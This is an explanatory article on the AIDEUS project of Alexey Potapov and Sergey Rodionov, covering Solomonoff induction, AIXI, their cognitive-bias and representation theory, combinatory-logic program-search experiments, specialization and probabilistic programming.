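# AIDEUS: Alexey Potapov and Sergey Rodionov's project to build artificial general intelligence

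## The AIDEUS project and the theory it started from

AIDEUS was a small research project in Russia to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to learn and act across a wide range of tasks and environments. Its leaders were Alexey Potapov, a computer-vision researcher in Saint Petersburg, and Sergey Rodionov, who worked at an astrophysics laboratory in Marseille. They started from a mathematical theory of a learner that can discover any pattern a computer program could produce. No computer can fully implement that theory, and they worked mostly on versions that might run. They also wrote about safety, particularly where such a machine should get its values.

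### People, funding and stated aims

AIDEUS's founding date is unclear. Its earliest dated paper, *Cognitive Bias for Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (September 2012), laid out a program of research. Potapov, Rodionov, Andrew Myasnikov and Galymzhan Begimov wrote it, and all four gave "AIDEUS, Russia" as their affiliation. Some of the ideas are older than the name, since Potapov had been publishing on the mathematics of image description since at least 2007.

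Potapov took a first degree in astronomy and mathematics, a doctorate in optoelectronic systems in 2005 and a higher doctorate in computer science in 2008, according to *Professor Alexey S. Potapov*, an undated biography on the site of the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival. He ran a laboratory for learnable image analysis at the Vavilov State Optical Institute and held a chair at ITMO, a technical university in Saint Petersburg. The biography describes AIDEUS as "aimed at creation of (safe) AGI", with the parentheses in the original. None of the seven papers it lists has safety as its main subject, but the biography may be older than the project's safety paper. In that paper, *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Potapov and Rodionov proposed that a machine should learn its values from other agents.

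The fullest outside description is an entry by Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, a catalogue from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank. They quote the project's website, where the stated goal was the "creation of a strong artificial intelligence" and the stated method was to "proceed from universal prediction models on the basis of algorithmic probability". They class the project as small, with no host institution and no partners. They list funding from the Russian government, Grant 074-U01, and say the grant did not appear to be military, though they could not confirm this. They describe the project's goals as humanitarian and intellectual, because the hope stated on the website was that superintelligence would help people understand their own thinking and solve scientific, technical,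 social and economic problems. They code AIDEUS as "active" on safety, unlike most projects in the survey, based on a 2014 publication, the journal version of the empathy paper.

Fitzgerald and colleagues mark AIDEUS as not open-source, which looks doubtful because Potapov and Rodionov's *Universal Induction with Varying Sets of Combinators* (2013) links to a public repository with the code for their experiments. The surveyors may have missed the repository, or they may not have counted it, since they also mark Tencent as not open-source on the grounds that it releases some software but not its AGI work.

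The end of the project is as hard to date as its beginning. The proceedings of the 2015 AGI conference (Bieger, Goertzel and Potapov, 2015) still list Potapov's affiliation as "AIDEUS and ITMO University". Baum (2017), in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, identified AIDEUS as one of 45 active projects. By March 2018, the title slide of Potapov's Moscow talk, *Universality and efficient inference* (Potapov, 2018), named ITMO and SingularityNET, a company-like network for trading AI services led by the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel, but not AIDEUS. The 2020 survey lists the project as inactive. Because the surveyors used only openly published information, this shows that public activity had stopped by then, but little about when or why.

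### Rewards and values

The website's one-line method combines two older theories. The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff developed algorithmic probability in the 1960s, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter later used it to define an agent that chooses the best action.

An agent is anything that perceives and acts. In Hutter's setting, the agent takes an action on each cycle, then receives an observation and a reward, which is a number scoring how things are going. A value function gives the total reward the agent can expect between now and some later cycle if it behaves in a certain way. For example, if a chess program receives 1 for a win and 0 at every other moment, sacrificing a queen earns a reward of 0, but the sacrifice has a value close to 1 if it forces checkmate.

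In the standard theory, the designer fixes the rewards in advance and the agent only estimates values. The AIDEUS papers follow this usage, except that in the 2012 paper Potapov and colleagues also use "value function" for whatever built-in quantity the agent maximizes, such as a survival function with two levels, "alive" and "dead".

### Measuring simplicity by program length

The agent has to make predictions to estimate values, but past data alone never determine which prediction is right. The string 01010101 fits the hypotheses "alternate forever" and "alternate for eight digits, then print only ones" equally well. Most people prefer the first because it is simpler. Algorithmic information theory makes that preference exact by treating every hypothesis as a computer program and counting a hypothesis as simple if its program is short.

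A program's length depends on the language it is written in. The reference machine is the universal computer, or programming language, in which length is measured. "Universal" means that it can run any computation that any other computer can run, given a suitable translator. The translator limits how much the choice of reference machine matters. If machine V can imitate machine U using a 1,000-bit emulator, then every program for U also runs on V with 1,000 extra bits, whether the data are a short string or a library.

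In *Extending Universal Intelligence Models with Formal Notion of Representation*, a 2012 AGI conference paper posted online the next year, Potapov and Rodionov (2013) review this argument and point out a weakness. Enough data will always outweigh the difference between two machines, but the amount needed can be enormous. Under the weighting described next, if a hypothesis takes 1,000 more bits to describe on one machine than on another, its starting weight can be lower by a factor of 2 to the power of 1,000, a number with 302 digits. A mathematician can disregard this factor because it is constant, but it is a practical problem for anyone building a machine.

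The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen reference machine. A string of a million zeros has a very low complexity because a program of a few dozen characters can print it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because the flips have no pattern that would shorten the program, so the program has to contain the record itself.

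No algorithm can compute this quantity for every string. To show that a program is the shortest, one must rule out all the shorter ones, and some of those keep running with no general way to tell whether they will ever stop and print the string. But finding any program that prints the string shows that the complexity is at most that program's length.

### Solomonoff induction

Kolmogorov complexity picks out a single program. Solomonoff induction keeps all of them. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, describe it as algorithmic information theory combined with the Bayesian framework, that is, with the practice of giving each hypothesis a starting weight and revising the weights as evidence comes in. The starting weight of a program *p* with length *l*(*p*) in bits is

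$$2^{-l(p)}$$

which is the chance of writing exactly that program by flipping a fair coin for each bit. Each extra bit halves the weight.

Suppose that only two programs reproduce everything observed so far, one 10 bits long and the other 13. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/8,192, a ratio of 8 to 1. If the shorter program predicts that the next digit is 0 and the longer one predicts 1, the learner gives 0 a probability of 8/9, about 89%. If the next digit is in fact 1, the 10-bit program is eliminated and later predictions depend only on the 13-bit program. Solomonoff induction does this with infinitely many programs. The probability of a continuation is the total weight of the programs that produce the data followed by that continuation, divided by the total weight of the programs that produce the data.

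The method is attractive because its predictions are guaranteed to converge on the true probabilities whenever a computable process generates the data. Potapov's 2018 slides also include a limit on the total error. Over an endless sequence of binary digits, the expected squared errors add up to at most about 0.35 times the Kolmogorov complexity of the process, or about 35 for a process that a 100-bit program describes. The limit is higher for more complicated processes, but the method can learn any process that a program can describe, which is what "universal" means throughout the AIDEUS papers.

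The same sum over all programs makes the method incomputable because, as before, one would have to know which programs eventually produce the data.

### AIXI

Hutter's agent, AIXI, uses Solomonoff's weights to decide what to do. Its hypotheses are programs that take the agent's actions as input and return observations and rewards, so that each one is a complete candidate for the world the agent lives in. Potapov and Rodionov write the rule for the action on cycle *k* like this:

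$$y_k = \arg\max_{Y_k}\ \max_{p:\,U(p\,x_{<k})=y_{<k}Y_k}\ \sum_{q:\,U(q\,y_{<k})=x_{<k}} 2^{-l(q)}\, V^{pq}_{k m_k}$$

*U* is the reference machine, *y* stands for actions and *x* for inputs (observations with their rewards), and the subscript *<k* means "everything before cycle *k*". The formula is easiest to read from right to left. *V* is the total reward from cycle *k* to a horizon *m*<sub>*k*</sub> when the agent follows a policy *p*, itself a program, in a world *q*. The sum covers every world program that would have returned exactly the inputs the agent received, given its past actions, and each world counts according to its Solomonoff weight. The agent finds the policy with the highest weighted total among those that agree with its past actions, and takes that policy's next action, *Y*<sub>*k*</sub>. When a new input arrives, the agent excludes the worlds that would not have returned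 it and repeats the calculation.

The two programs from before can serve as worlds. In the 10-bit world, turning left earns a total reward of 2 and turning right earns nothing. In the 13-bit world, turning left earns nothing and turning right earns 20. With weights of 8 to 1, left scores 8 × 2 = 16 and right scores 1 × 20 = 20, so AIXI turns right, even though it treats the 13-bit world as eight times less likely. If turning right earned 15 instead of 20, AIXI would turn left.

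The rule contains nothing specific to chess, driving or conversation, and AIXI would in theory learn any of them given the history and the rewards. The rule also leaves the choice of rewards entirely to whoever supplies them, and the safety paper starts from this point.

AIXI is impractical as a design for a machine, and Potapov and Rodionov knew it. Potapov calls it "practically impossible" in his slides. Hutter defined a version with a limit on computing time, AIXI*tl*, which is computable and optimal up to a constant slowdown. But the constant can be huge, because the method still searches through programs, and the number of candidates doubles with every bit of length. There are about a thousand programs of 10 bits and about a trillion of 40. A program that describes an image can be more than a million bits long, and Potapov and colleagues put the number of alternatives in that case at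 far more than 10 to the power of 100,000.

The second difficulty is the amount of experience an agent needs. An agent that starts with no assumptions about its surroundings has to act many times before it knows which world it is in. Potapov and Rodionov warn that even with infinite computing power, it might need a long time to learn how to ensure its own survival.

### Cognitive architectures

Most people trying to build AGI around 2012 took a different approach from AIDEUS and designed cognitive architectures. A cognitive architecture is a design for a whole mind, assembled from parts such as perception, memory, attention and planning. Some architectures imitate the brain from neurons up, others start with logic and symbols, and many combine the two.

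Potapov and colleagues discuss OpenCog, an open-source framework associated with Goertzel, as their example. They quote the rationale that Hart and Goertzel gave for it in 2008, which draws on the brain, where "no one part is particularly intelligent on its own" but the parts reach human-level intelligence by working together in the right architecture. Hart and Goertzel added that nobody knew how far properly integrating the best existing AI algorithms could go. Such a system runs on ordinary computers because each part has built-in assumptions that keep its search small.

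Those assumptions limit what an algorithm can learn. One that fits straight lines to data cannot find the pattern in the digits of pi, even though a short program generates them, because no straight line expresses that pattern. The 2012 paper describes the practical algorithms of the time as working in "Turing-incomplete" model spaces, meaning that they could not represent some of the patterns a computer program can produce, whereas Solomonoff induction covers all of them.

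The 2012 criticism fits some architectures better than others, and it may not fit OpenCog well. In his 2018 slides, Potapov himself says that OpenCog can represent knowledge in a Turing-complete way. But the criticism was about learning algorithms, and a system that can represent a pattern can't necessarily find it in data.

AIXI could learn anything computable, but it would never finish its first calculation. Cognitive architectures did run, but they could learn only the kinds of pattern their designers had provided for. Potapov and colleagues wrote that "most cognitive architectures are as non-universal as the universal models are inefficient". The aim of AIDEUS was to combine universality with efficiency. They saw two ways to do this, making the architectures universal or making the universal models efficient, and they chose the second.

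## The 2012 papers on making a universal learner practical

AIDEUS started from the universal models because Potapov and colleagues doubted that adding parts to an architecture could make it universal. They claimed that "no combination of non-universal (weak) cognitive functions" would produce a universal intelligence. They drew an analogy with the history of computing, in which early automata each carried out one built-in procedure, and general-purpose computers became possible once mathematicians had described a universal machine that could imitate all the others. They thought AGI would likewise need a universal learner at its core, with perception, memory and other functions added later to make it fast.

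They called these additions a cognitive bias, meaning prior knowledge and search shortcuts that adapt a universal learner to our world, rather than the systematic error of judgment the phrase refers to in psychology. The bias can make some hypotheses more likely than others and shorten some searches, but it must not rule out any hypothesis.

### The Ideal Minimal Intelligence

Potapov and colleagues did not think any existing model was good enough to be the core. They imagined two copies of AIXI*tl*, the time-limited version of AIXI, playing rock-paper-scissors repeatedly. The copy with more computing power would win, although a player choosing at random would draw on average against anyone. A real agent always faces a world with more computing power than it has, so it may sometimes need to act at random. AIXI's theory does not model this.

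They also discussed the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will increase its future rewards. An agent that learns from experience can rarely prove this, so they wanted a "softer" kind of self-improvement, for which no theory existed. They gave the name Ideal Minimal Intelligence to an imaginary model with all these problems solved, rather than argue over which existing model came closest to it.

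Even this agent would be impractical. It would eventually make its own search efficient, but like AIXI it would first need an enormous amount of experience. Faster hardware would not help much, because an agent can't learn which plants are poisonous by computation alone. Animals inherit the results of their ancestors' trials. Potapov and colleagues regarded evolution as an efficient self-improving search, and concluded that an agent without this inheritance would probably have to repeat all of evolution. They offered no estimate or proof. The cognitive bias is meant to supply the inheritance, and they expected it to be so large that it would almost hide the universal core.

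### What the cognitive functions save

On this view, perception, memory and planning give the Ideal Minimal Intelligence no new abilities. They save it computing time or experience.

Without perception, the agent would have to search for a program that generates each image from scratch, which would be hopeless. Natural perception favors regularities that are common in the real world, but people can still learn to recognize almost any kind of stimulus. Machine vision in 2012 was less flexible, and Potapov and colleagues wrote that it was always easy to find a class of stimuli that such a system could not learn.

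Planning saves computation by letting an agent adjust an earlier plan instead of considering every sequence of actions again. People also plan with large units such as "go to the station" instead of single muscle movements, using larger units for plans that reach further ahead. Memory similarly lets an agent reuse its models of the world. The Ideal Minimal Intelligence stores its raw history and builds a model of everything at each moment, whereas an agent with a structured memory can retrieve an old model and correct it. Potapov and colleagues suggested that semantic memory (general facts) holds the agent's ways of describing things and episodic memory holds the descriptions of particular events.

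Attention directs computation to where it matters most, such as the most informative part of a scene. Theory of mind, the ability to understand others as having beliefs and aims, mainly reduces the amount of experience a learner needs. Other agents are among the most complicated things in the world, and working out how they function from their behavior alone would take a very long time. A learner that expects to meet other minds has a large head start, and if it also has language, it can receive parts of their models directly instead of working them out itself.

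The paper has no experiments or formulas. Potapov and colleagues judged the program "feasible" based on partial results from various researchers, but admitted that nobody had a general theory of how an agent could invent its own search shortcuts.

### Whether limited parts can make a universal whole

The claim about combinations is false if taken literally. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes a program of three rules that each replace one piece of text with another. Applied in a fixed order of priority, the rules divide eleven strokes by five and give 2 with remainder 1. Systems of such rules can carry out any computation, though no single rule can do much.

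Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, points out that a deterministic language model reading inputs of limited length is only a finite automaton, the kind of machine that Potapov and colleagues contrasted with computers. He connected one such model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, to an external memory through simple text-matching rules, and the combination exactly simulated a universal computer with 15 states and two symbols. The analogy used by Potapov and colleagues has the same problem, since a universal Turing machine consists of a finite controller and a tape, and neither is universal alone.

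The claim is stronger when applied to learning, which was their subject. Schuurmans wrote the program for his universal computer himself, as a set of prompts, and the model learned nothing. Soar, a long-lived cognitive architecture, comes closer because it writes new rules for itself. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) explains that when Soar can't choose between actions, it sets up a smaller problem, then turns the solution into a rule so that it doesn't have to repeat the search. But the new rule records an answer that Soar had already reached with its old rules.

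Still, one could build a universal learner from a counter that lists programs, an interpreter that runs them and a memory that keeps the ones matching the data, all of which consist of simple parts. The weaker claim that a collection of limited learners will not become universal unless its designer makes some part of it search the space of all programs still holds. Potapov and colleagues partly conceded this by allowing that architectures could be made universal too.

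People who build architectures have a different objection, that universality is the easy half of the problem. In *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017), Goertzel writes that the mathematical theory of general intelligence "doesn't help much" with feasible systems because it mostly describes agents with impossible amounts of computing power. He proposes that a mind needs a separate learning process for each kind of memory, such as facts, skills and episodes. Each process will get stuck when it faces too many combinations, and the others can then help it. A reasoning process with too many possible next steps might use a remembered episode to choose among them. In *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), Goertzel adds that scaling down a universal model would take approximations so clever that they would amount to new approaches to AGI. This seems right, and Potapov and Rodionov nearly concede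 it when they expect the bias to hide the core.

AI development then followed neither side's plan. According to Sumers and colleagues, architectures lost popularity because they needed many hand-written rules and worked only where logical statements could describe the situation. Language models removed much of that burden, and engineers now add memory, planning and error recovery around them. Fan and Lan compared ten historical architectures with 42 specialized modern systems and found that the modern ones had adopted many of the old mechanisms, often by reinventing them. AIDEUS had recommended roughly this order of construction, with a general learner first and cognitive functions added around it, although nobody derived these systems from Solomonoff induction.

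### Representations

In their 2012 conference paper, Potapov and Rodionov worked out mathematically the part of the bias that concerns perception. They began with the minimum description length principle, a standard practical substitute for Solomonoff induction. Under this principle, the best model is the one that minimizes the length of the model plus the length of the data encoded with its help. In practice an engineer invents a new code for each task, and the resulting system can learn only what the code allows. Potapov and Rodionov wanted the learner to find the code on its own.

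They called the code a representation. Let *A* be a collection of data strings, such as images, and let *U* be the reference machine. A program *S* is a representation of *A* if, for every string α in *A*, there are strings μ and δ such that

$$U(S\mu\delta)=\alpha$$

Together, μ and δ form the description of α. The regular part, μ, is the model of this particular item, and δ is the remainder, treated as noise. For a collection of handwritten digits, *S* might be a program that draws pen strokes. For one digit, μ would give the positions of the strokes and δ would list the stray specks of ink.

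This definition is very permissive. A program that merely copies its input is a representation of everything. The representational minimum description length (RMDL) rule separates good representations from bad ones by choosing the *S* that minimizes

$$l(S)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}K_U(\alpha_i\mid S)$$

where *l*(*S*) is the length of the representation and *K*<sub>*U*</sub>(α<sub>*i*</sub> | *S*) is the length of the shortest description of item *i* once *S* is available.

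Suppose ten images each take 1,000 bits to describe alone, and 600 of those bits are the same every time. Describing the images separately takes 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 bits. A representation that stores the shared 600 bits once leaves 400 for each image, so the total falls to 600 + 10 × 400 = 4,600. The copying program scores about 10,000 because it shortens nothing. A program that stores all ten images whole needs only a 4-bit index to pick one out, but the program is 10,000 bits long and could not describe an eleventh image.

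Representations also shorten the search for models. The time an exhaustive search takes doubles with every added bit, so finding several models together multiplies their search times, while finding them one at a time only adds them. With a 20-bit representation and five 10-bit models, a joint search takes about 2<sup>20</sup> × 2<sup>50</sup> = 2<sup>70</sup> steps. Searching for the five models separately under each candidate representation takes about 2<sup>20</sup> × 5 × 2<sup>10</sup> = 5 × 2<sup>30</sup> steps. At a billion steps a second, the joint search would take about 37,000 years and the separate one about five seconds.

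The saving depends on the representation being short. In the image example the representation is 600 bits long, so there are about 10¹⁸⁰ candidates, and splitting up the images does not reduce that number. Exhaustive search could not find the right one, so in practice either a person must supply it or the learner needs shortcuts that the paper does not provide.

A single representation can serve only one of the senses, and it need not be able to express every pattern. Potapov and Rodionov preserve universality by letting the agent search for new representations among all programs and replace its old ones during its lifetime.

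### Levels and feedback

Splitting up the data creates a problem for prediction, because an agent could not use its models of earlier images to predict the next one if the models were truly independent. Potapov and Rodionov therefore add levels. The models from the first level become the data for the second, whose models capture regularities among them, and so on upward. Each level passes μ to the next and leaves δ behind as noise. The total description length is the length of the top model plus the length of the noise left at every level.

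Building the levels from the bottom up is fast but prone to error, because the first level's result is fixed before the higher levels are used. Suppose a handwritten word could be "clog" or "dog". From the ink alone, "clog" leaves 20 bits unexplained and "dog" leaves 22, so a bottom-up system chooses "clog". But the next word is "barked", and at the sentence level "clog" adds 25 bits and "dog" only 15. The total is 45 bits for "clog" and 37 for "dog", so "dog" was the better reading.

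Searching all the levels at once would find the best total but bring back the enormous joint search. As a compromise, Potapov and Rodionov borrow adaptive resonance, the neuroscientist Stephen Grossberg's theory of feedback in the brain. Each level keeps several candidates, and candidates on neighboring levels support or suppress one another according to the total description length. In the example, the first level would keep both readings until the sentence level favored "dog". They report no experiment in the paper showing how often this recovers the best answer.

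### The limits they admitted

Potapov and Rodionov acknowledged that splitting the task makes the models longer in total, because separate descriptions repeat whatever the representation doesn't capture. In their words, representations "trade computational complexity for algorithmic complexity". In computer vision the task is already split, since each image arrives separately. But a universal agent receives one continuous history and has to decide where to split it, and Potapov and Rodionov noted that their method of doing so was not universal.

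The RMDL rule also doesn't account for running time. It ranks a 50-bit program that runs for a year above a 51-bit program that gives the same answer in a second. They proposed rebuilding the rule on Levin complexity, which adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length. This would add about 25 more bits to the slow program's total than to the fast one's, so the rule would select the fast program.

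*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) later dealt with time differently, by considering only models that can run within a given limit on computation. It selects the model with the shortest total description. The length of that model is the data's "epiplexity", the amount of structure an observer with the same limit can learn, and everything else counts as random. The split resembles μ and δ, but it depends on the observer. The output of a good pseudorandom number generator has low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program produces it, yet it looks like noise to anyone who lacks the key and has limited time. Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from the training curves of neural networks and use it to choose training data, a more modest purpose than building an agent.

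The third gap concerns actions. Potapov and Rodionov wanted large units like "open the door", but saw that these help only if they reduce the number of sequences to search. An agent that plans 12 steps ahead with 10 elementary actions has 10<sup>12</sup> possible sequences. With 20 larger actions that take four steps each, it has 20<sup>3</sup> = 8,000. But if it treats every four-step combination as a larger action, it has 10,000 larger actions and again 10<sup>12</sup> sequences. Choosing useful larger actions requires a rule that accounts for the amount of search. They did not have one, and presented representations for actions "only as an idea".

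### Putting knowledge into the reference machine

The representation paper also offers a more basic way to add bias, through the choice of reference machine. Potapov and Rodionov, following Solomonoff and others, thought the dependence on this choice was useful, because a designer can choose a machine on which programs suited to our world are short. Most theorists treated this dependence as a nuisance.

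Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a similar idea a firmer basis. They first show why a learner needs some bias. Suppose a function assigns one of 19 values to each of 19 inputs, and a learner has seen three of its values. About 288 quintillion functions fit those three, and they are split equally among all 19 possible values for the next input. Evolution doesn't remove the need for bias. If the first creatures computed all possible functions in equal numbers, and every creature that gave a wrong answer died, the survivors would still do no better than chance on the next question. The Ideal Minimal Intelligence could repeat evolution only because it already favors short programs.

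They propose a bias toward programs that are short given what the observer already knows. The reference machine *U* stays fixed, and they add a second input *q* containing all of that information, such as a snapshot of the web. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but a short command can fetch it if *q* includes a copy. If *q* already contained the 600 bits shared by the ten images, and a 20-bit address located them, the total would drop from 4,600 bits to 4,020.

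Their main theorem compares this predictor, *M*<sup>*q*</sup>, with any rival μ<sub>*p*</sub> that runs a program *p* on data *x*:

$$L(M^q,x)-L(\mu_p,x)\le MI^q(p:x)+c$$

*L* is the total prediction loss in bits, and *c* depends only on *U*. *MI*<sup>*q*</sup>(*p*:*x*) is the information about the data that the rival's program contains and *q* does not. A rival can therefore have a much lower loss only if its program already contains such information.

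The two approaches are mathematically close, since a fixed machine with *q* attached is a customized machine. The RMDL rule counts the length of a representation and so has to select one, whereas the observer can use anything in *q* by adding only the length of an address. Ebtekar and colleagues also have a better way to choose the bias, which is to use whatever the observer already knows. But their predictor is incomputable and they leave out computing time, so their theorem supports the idea that bias and universality are compatible, though it doesn't provide the efficiency AIDEUS wanted from the bias.

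They see some evidence that modern neural networks favor simple functions, but are cautious about what it proves. The ability of networks to approximate any function does not explain why they learn well, since histograms can also approximate any function. Whether networks favor short programs in general is still open.

The compatibility is also less secure when the learner runs on a real computer. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) accepts that enough data will remove the effect of the choice of machine on the incomputable predictors. But he shows that computable approximations to them do not always converge, so a practical learner may never lose its initial bias.

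For an agent that acts, a bad bias can be permanent even with unlimited computing power. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct a "dogmatic prior" for AIXI that gives most of the weight to a world where departing from a certain routine earns zero reward forever. While AIXI follows the routine, this world looks exactly like the ordinary ones, so its weight never falls. If all the other worlds together have a hundredth of its weight, leaving the routine has an expected reward of less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and AIXI will stick to any routine it expects to earn more than that.

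This prior rules nothing out, so it meets AIDEUS's condition for an acceptable bias. But the agent never learns that the threat is empty. Leike and Hutter note that an extra drive to explore can reduce the problem. Potapov and colleagues had suggested building in curiosity, though their reason was to help the agent survive.

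## The program-search experiments and the turn to probabilistic programming

The 2012 papers left open how a designer should choose the reference machine. In *Universal Induction with Varying Sets of Combinators*, Potapov and Rodionov studied this experimentally by searching for short programs in several closely related languages and comparing how often the search succeeded.

### Programs made of combinators

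The languages were versions of combinatory logic, in which a program is a string of symbols and running it means rewriting the string. A combinator is a symbol with its own rewriting rule. In the rules below, *x*, *y* and *z* stand for any expressions.

| Combinator | Rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| K | K*xy* → *x* | drops the second item |
| S | S*xyz* → *xz*(*yz*) | gives the third item to both of the others |
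| I | I*x* → *x* | changes nothing |
| B | B*xyz* → *x*(*yz*) | groups the last two items |
| C | C*xyz* → *xzy* | swaps the last two items |
| W | W*xy* → *xyy* | doubles the second item |
| Y | Y*x* → *x*(Y*x*) | repeats its item forever |

S and K alone can express any computable function. Potapov and Rodionov added 0 and 1, which have no reduction rules, so that an expression could produce binary data. For example, S10(01) becomes 1(01)(0(01)), which is 101001 without the brackets.

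The expression SWW(B0) produces zeros forever:

$$SWW(B0)\to W(B0)(W(B0))\to B0(W(B0))(W(B0))\to 0\,(W(B0)(W(B0)))$$

The three steps use the rules for S, W and B. They end with a 0 followed by the expression the first step produced, so the last two steps repeat, adding another 0 each time. Y0 produces the same repeating 0s with two symbols instead of five. A new combinator makes some programs shorter without making any new computation possible, so choosing a set of combinators amounts to choosing a reference machine.

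### The search and its results

Potapov and Rodionov searched with genetic programming, a method modeled on breeding. It starts with random programs. In each round it makes new ones by swapping randomly chosen parts of two existing programs, and sometimes deletes a part or changes a symbol. It then scores the programs on length and on how well their output matches the target string, and keeps the best. Combinatory logic suits this method because swapping parts always gives another valid expression, whereas a random piece of a Turing machine program may mean nothing on its own.

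The search used a population of 2,000 programs and generated 4,000 candidates each round before selection. It usually settled within 500 rounds, or about two million candidates per run. Potapov and Rodionov ran each task many times.

The first target was a string of about 20 zeros. With the basic set (S, K, 0 and 1), the search reliably found short programs that printed the string and stopped. It found programs that print zeros forever only when the target was as long as 80 zeros, and then in only about 27% of runs. After Potapov and Rodionov added I, B, C and W, every run on the shorter string found the endless program SWW(B0) or an equivalent within a few tens of rounds. Comparing these success rates probably understates the advantage of the extended set, because the basic set found no endless programs from the shorter string.

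The result reversed on a harder string, made of 25 random digits followed by the first 20 of them again, whose natural continuation was the remaining five, 11010. With the basic set, every run found an exact program and usually the right continuation. With the extended set, only about 60% of runs found an exact program, though the programs they found were shorter. Adding only Y to the basic set was worse still. The population filled with short, inaccurate programs such as Y(S0011), and Potapov and Rodionov called Y an "anti-heuristic" for this task.

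Part of the difficulty comes from the larger alphabet. The basic set has four symbols and the extended set has eight, so, ignoring brackets, there are as many 10-symbol programs in the extended set as 15-symbol programs in the basic one. An exhaustive search would therefore benefit from the extra combinators only if they shortened the program by more than a third. This is only a rough guide for genetic programming, which does not try every program, but it shows why a shorter program can be harder to find.

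In the last string, the groups of zeros between the ones grew longer: 01, 001, 0001 and so on. A short loop in an ordinary programming language prints this sequence, but the search found exact programs in fewer than 20% of attempts, and those programs predicted badly. One continued the string with 0001, although the next group of zeros should have been the longest yet. Potapov and Rodionov pointed out that the shortest program need not predict well on its own, because Solomonoff induction combines many programs, but they admitted that the result was "far from ideal".

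Potapov and Rodionov concluded that nobody can choose the best set of combinators in advance, because it depends on both the task and the search method. The theory in the 2012 papers mostly compares machines by program length, and by that measure an extra combinator seems to do little harm. The experiments show, however, that it can make a real search fail. The evidence comes from only a few strings of at most a few dozen digits, and as the two noted, much more efficient methods exist for finding repeating patterns. They wanted the learner to extend its set of combinators as it solved problems, but did not build this.

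### Specialization

The next year they tried to reduce computation by preparing for a particular kind of data. *Making Universal Induction Efficient by Specialization* (Potapov and Rodionov, 2014) borrowed specialization, a technique from compiler design that turns a general program into a faster one by fixing one of its inputs in advance. For example, a program that raises *x* to the power *n* needs a loop, but if *n* is always 2, it can just compute *x* × *x*.

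In their case the general program is a search. It takes a representation *S*, which rebuilds items from short descriptions, and an item *x*, and tries one description after another until *S* produces *x*. Fixing *S* would ideally replace the search with a program *S′* that computes the description directly, so that

$$S(S'(x))=x$$

On this view, an edge detector in computer vision is a universal learner that an engineer has specialized to images by hand.

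Potapov and Rodionov had no tool that could do it automatically. The standard techniques guarantee only a linear speedup, which is little help when the search time doubles with every bit. They used genetic programming to look for *S* and *S′* together, and compared this with looking for *S* and a separate description *y*<sub>*i*</sub> of every string. The search times are roughly proportional to

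$$2^{l(S)}\,2^{l(S')}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2^{l(S)}\sum_i 2^{l(y_i)}$$

so the paired search is faster when the descriptions are longer than *S′*, as they often are for noisy data.

One test used 16 strings, each a 0 followed by 12 random digits. The best representation puts a 0 in front of the 12 digits, and CK removes it. For example, CK011 becomes K101, which becomes 11. Each string has 4,096 possible 12-digit descriptions, but the 11-symbol alphabet allows only 121 two-symbol expressions. The paired search found this solution, and the other search found no exact one.

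Another set consisted of ten copies of 11100101. The search for separate descriptions got stuck with 1110 as the representation and 0101 as each description, because lengthening the representation by one digit would have made all ten descriptions wrong. The paired search solved this set. When each string was a four-digit block written twice, both methods succeeded in only 25% of runs.

A complete shortcut is impossible for a universal reference machine, because *S′* would have to give the shortest program for any string, which no algorithm can do. Potapov and Rodionov, who both still listed AIDEUS as an affiliation, therefore kept the search and specialized one step of it in *Genetic algorithms with DNN-based trainable crossover as an example of partial specialization* (2018). They replaced the random recombination in a genetic algorithm with a neural network that takes two candidate solutions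 and the details of the task and outputs a new candidate.

They tested this on systems of five linear equations. A network trained to output the answer directly did poorly. The genetic algorithm with the trained step got close to the answer in a few rounds, much faster than an ordinary genetic algorithm, but its final answers were slightly less precise. On quadratic functions, it was both faster and more precise than the ordinary one. For fitting a simple classifier, the direct network was almost optimal without any search, so the right amount of specialization depends on the problem.

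The trained networks worked badly on problems outside the range of their training examples. They interpolated between cases instead of learning the division that gives the minimum of a quadratic function. Potapov and Rodionov also found that giving the network one candidate solution instead of two made little difference. The benefit therefore came almost entirely from using the details of the task rather than from combining solutions.

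### The turn to probabilistic programming

Specialization needs a general method to start from, and Potapov thought probabilistic programming could supply one. A probabilistic program makes random choices and sets a condition on the outcome, and the language's inference engine looks for choices that satisfy the condition. *A Step from Probabilistic Programming to Cognitive Architectures* (Potapov, 2016) gives the example of a program that picks a random *x* from 0 to 9 and requires that *x* + 5 = 10. The simplest engine runs the program repeatedly and discards the runs that fail. It needs ten attempts on average to find that *x* is 5, and would need a million if *x* had a million possible values.

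Probabilistic programming is attractive because the same general engine can handle both learning and reasoning. If a program's random choices generate another program, inference becomes a form of universal induction. But a general engine is also inefficient, because it lacks shortcuts such as subtracting 5 from 10, which a person who knows arithmetic would use. A language designer could build in this and many other shortcuts, but Potapov argued that no fixed engine would be efficient on every problem, since such an engine would already have to be a mature AGI.

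He let programs use declared knowledge, as cognitive architectures do. A programmer could state that an integer is a number and that pi is a real number. A program could then request "a number", and the system would choose among the linked concepts. The weights on the links would act as the learner's bias and could vary with context.

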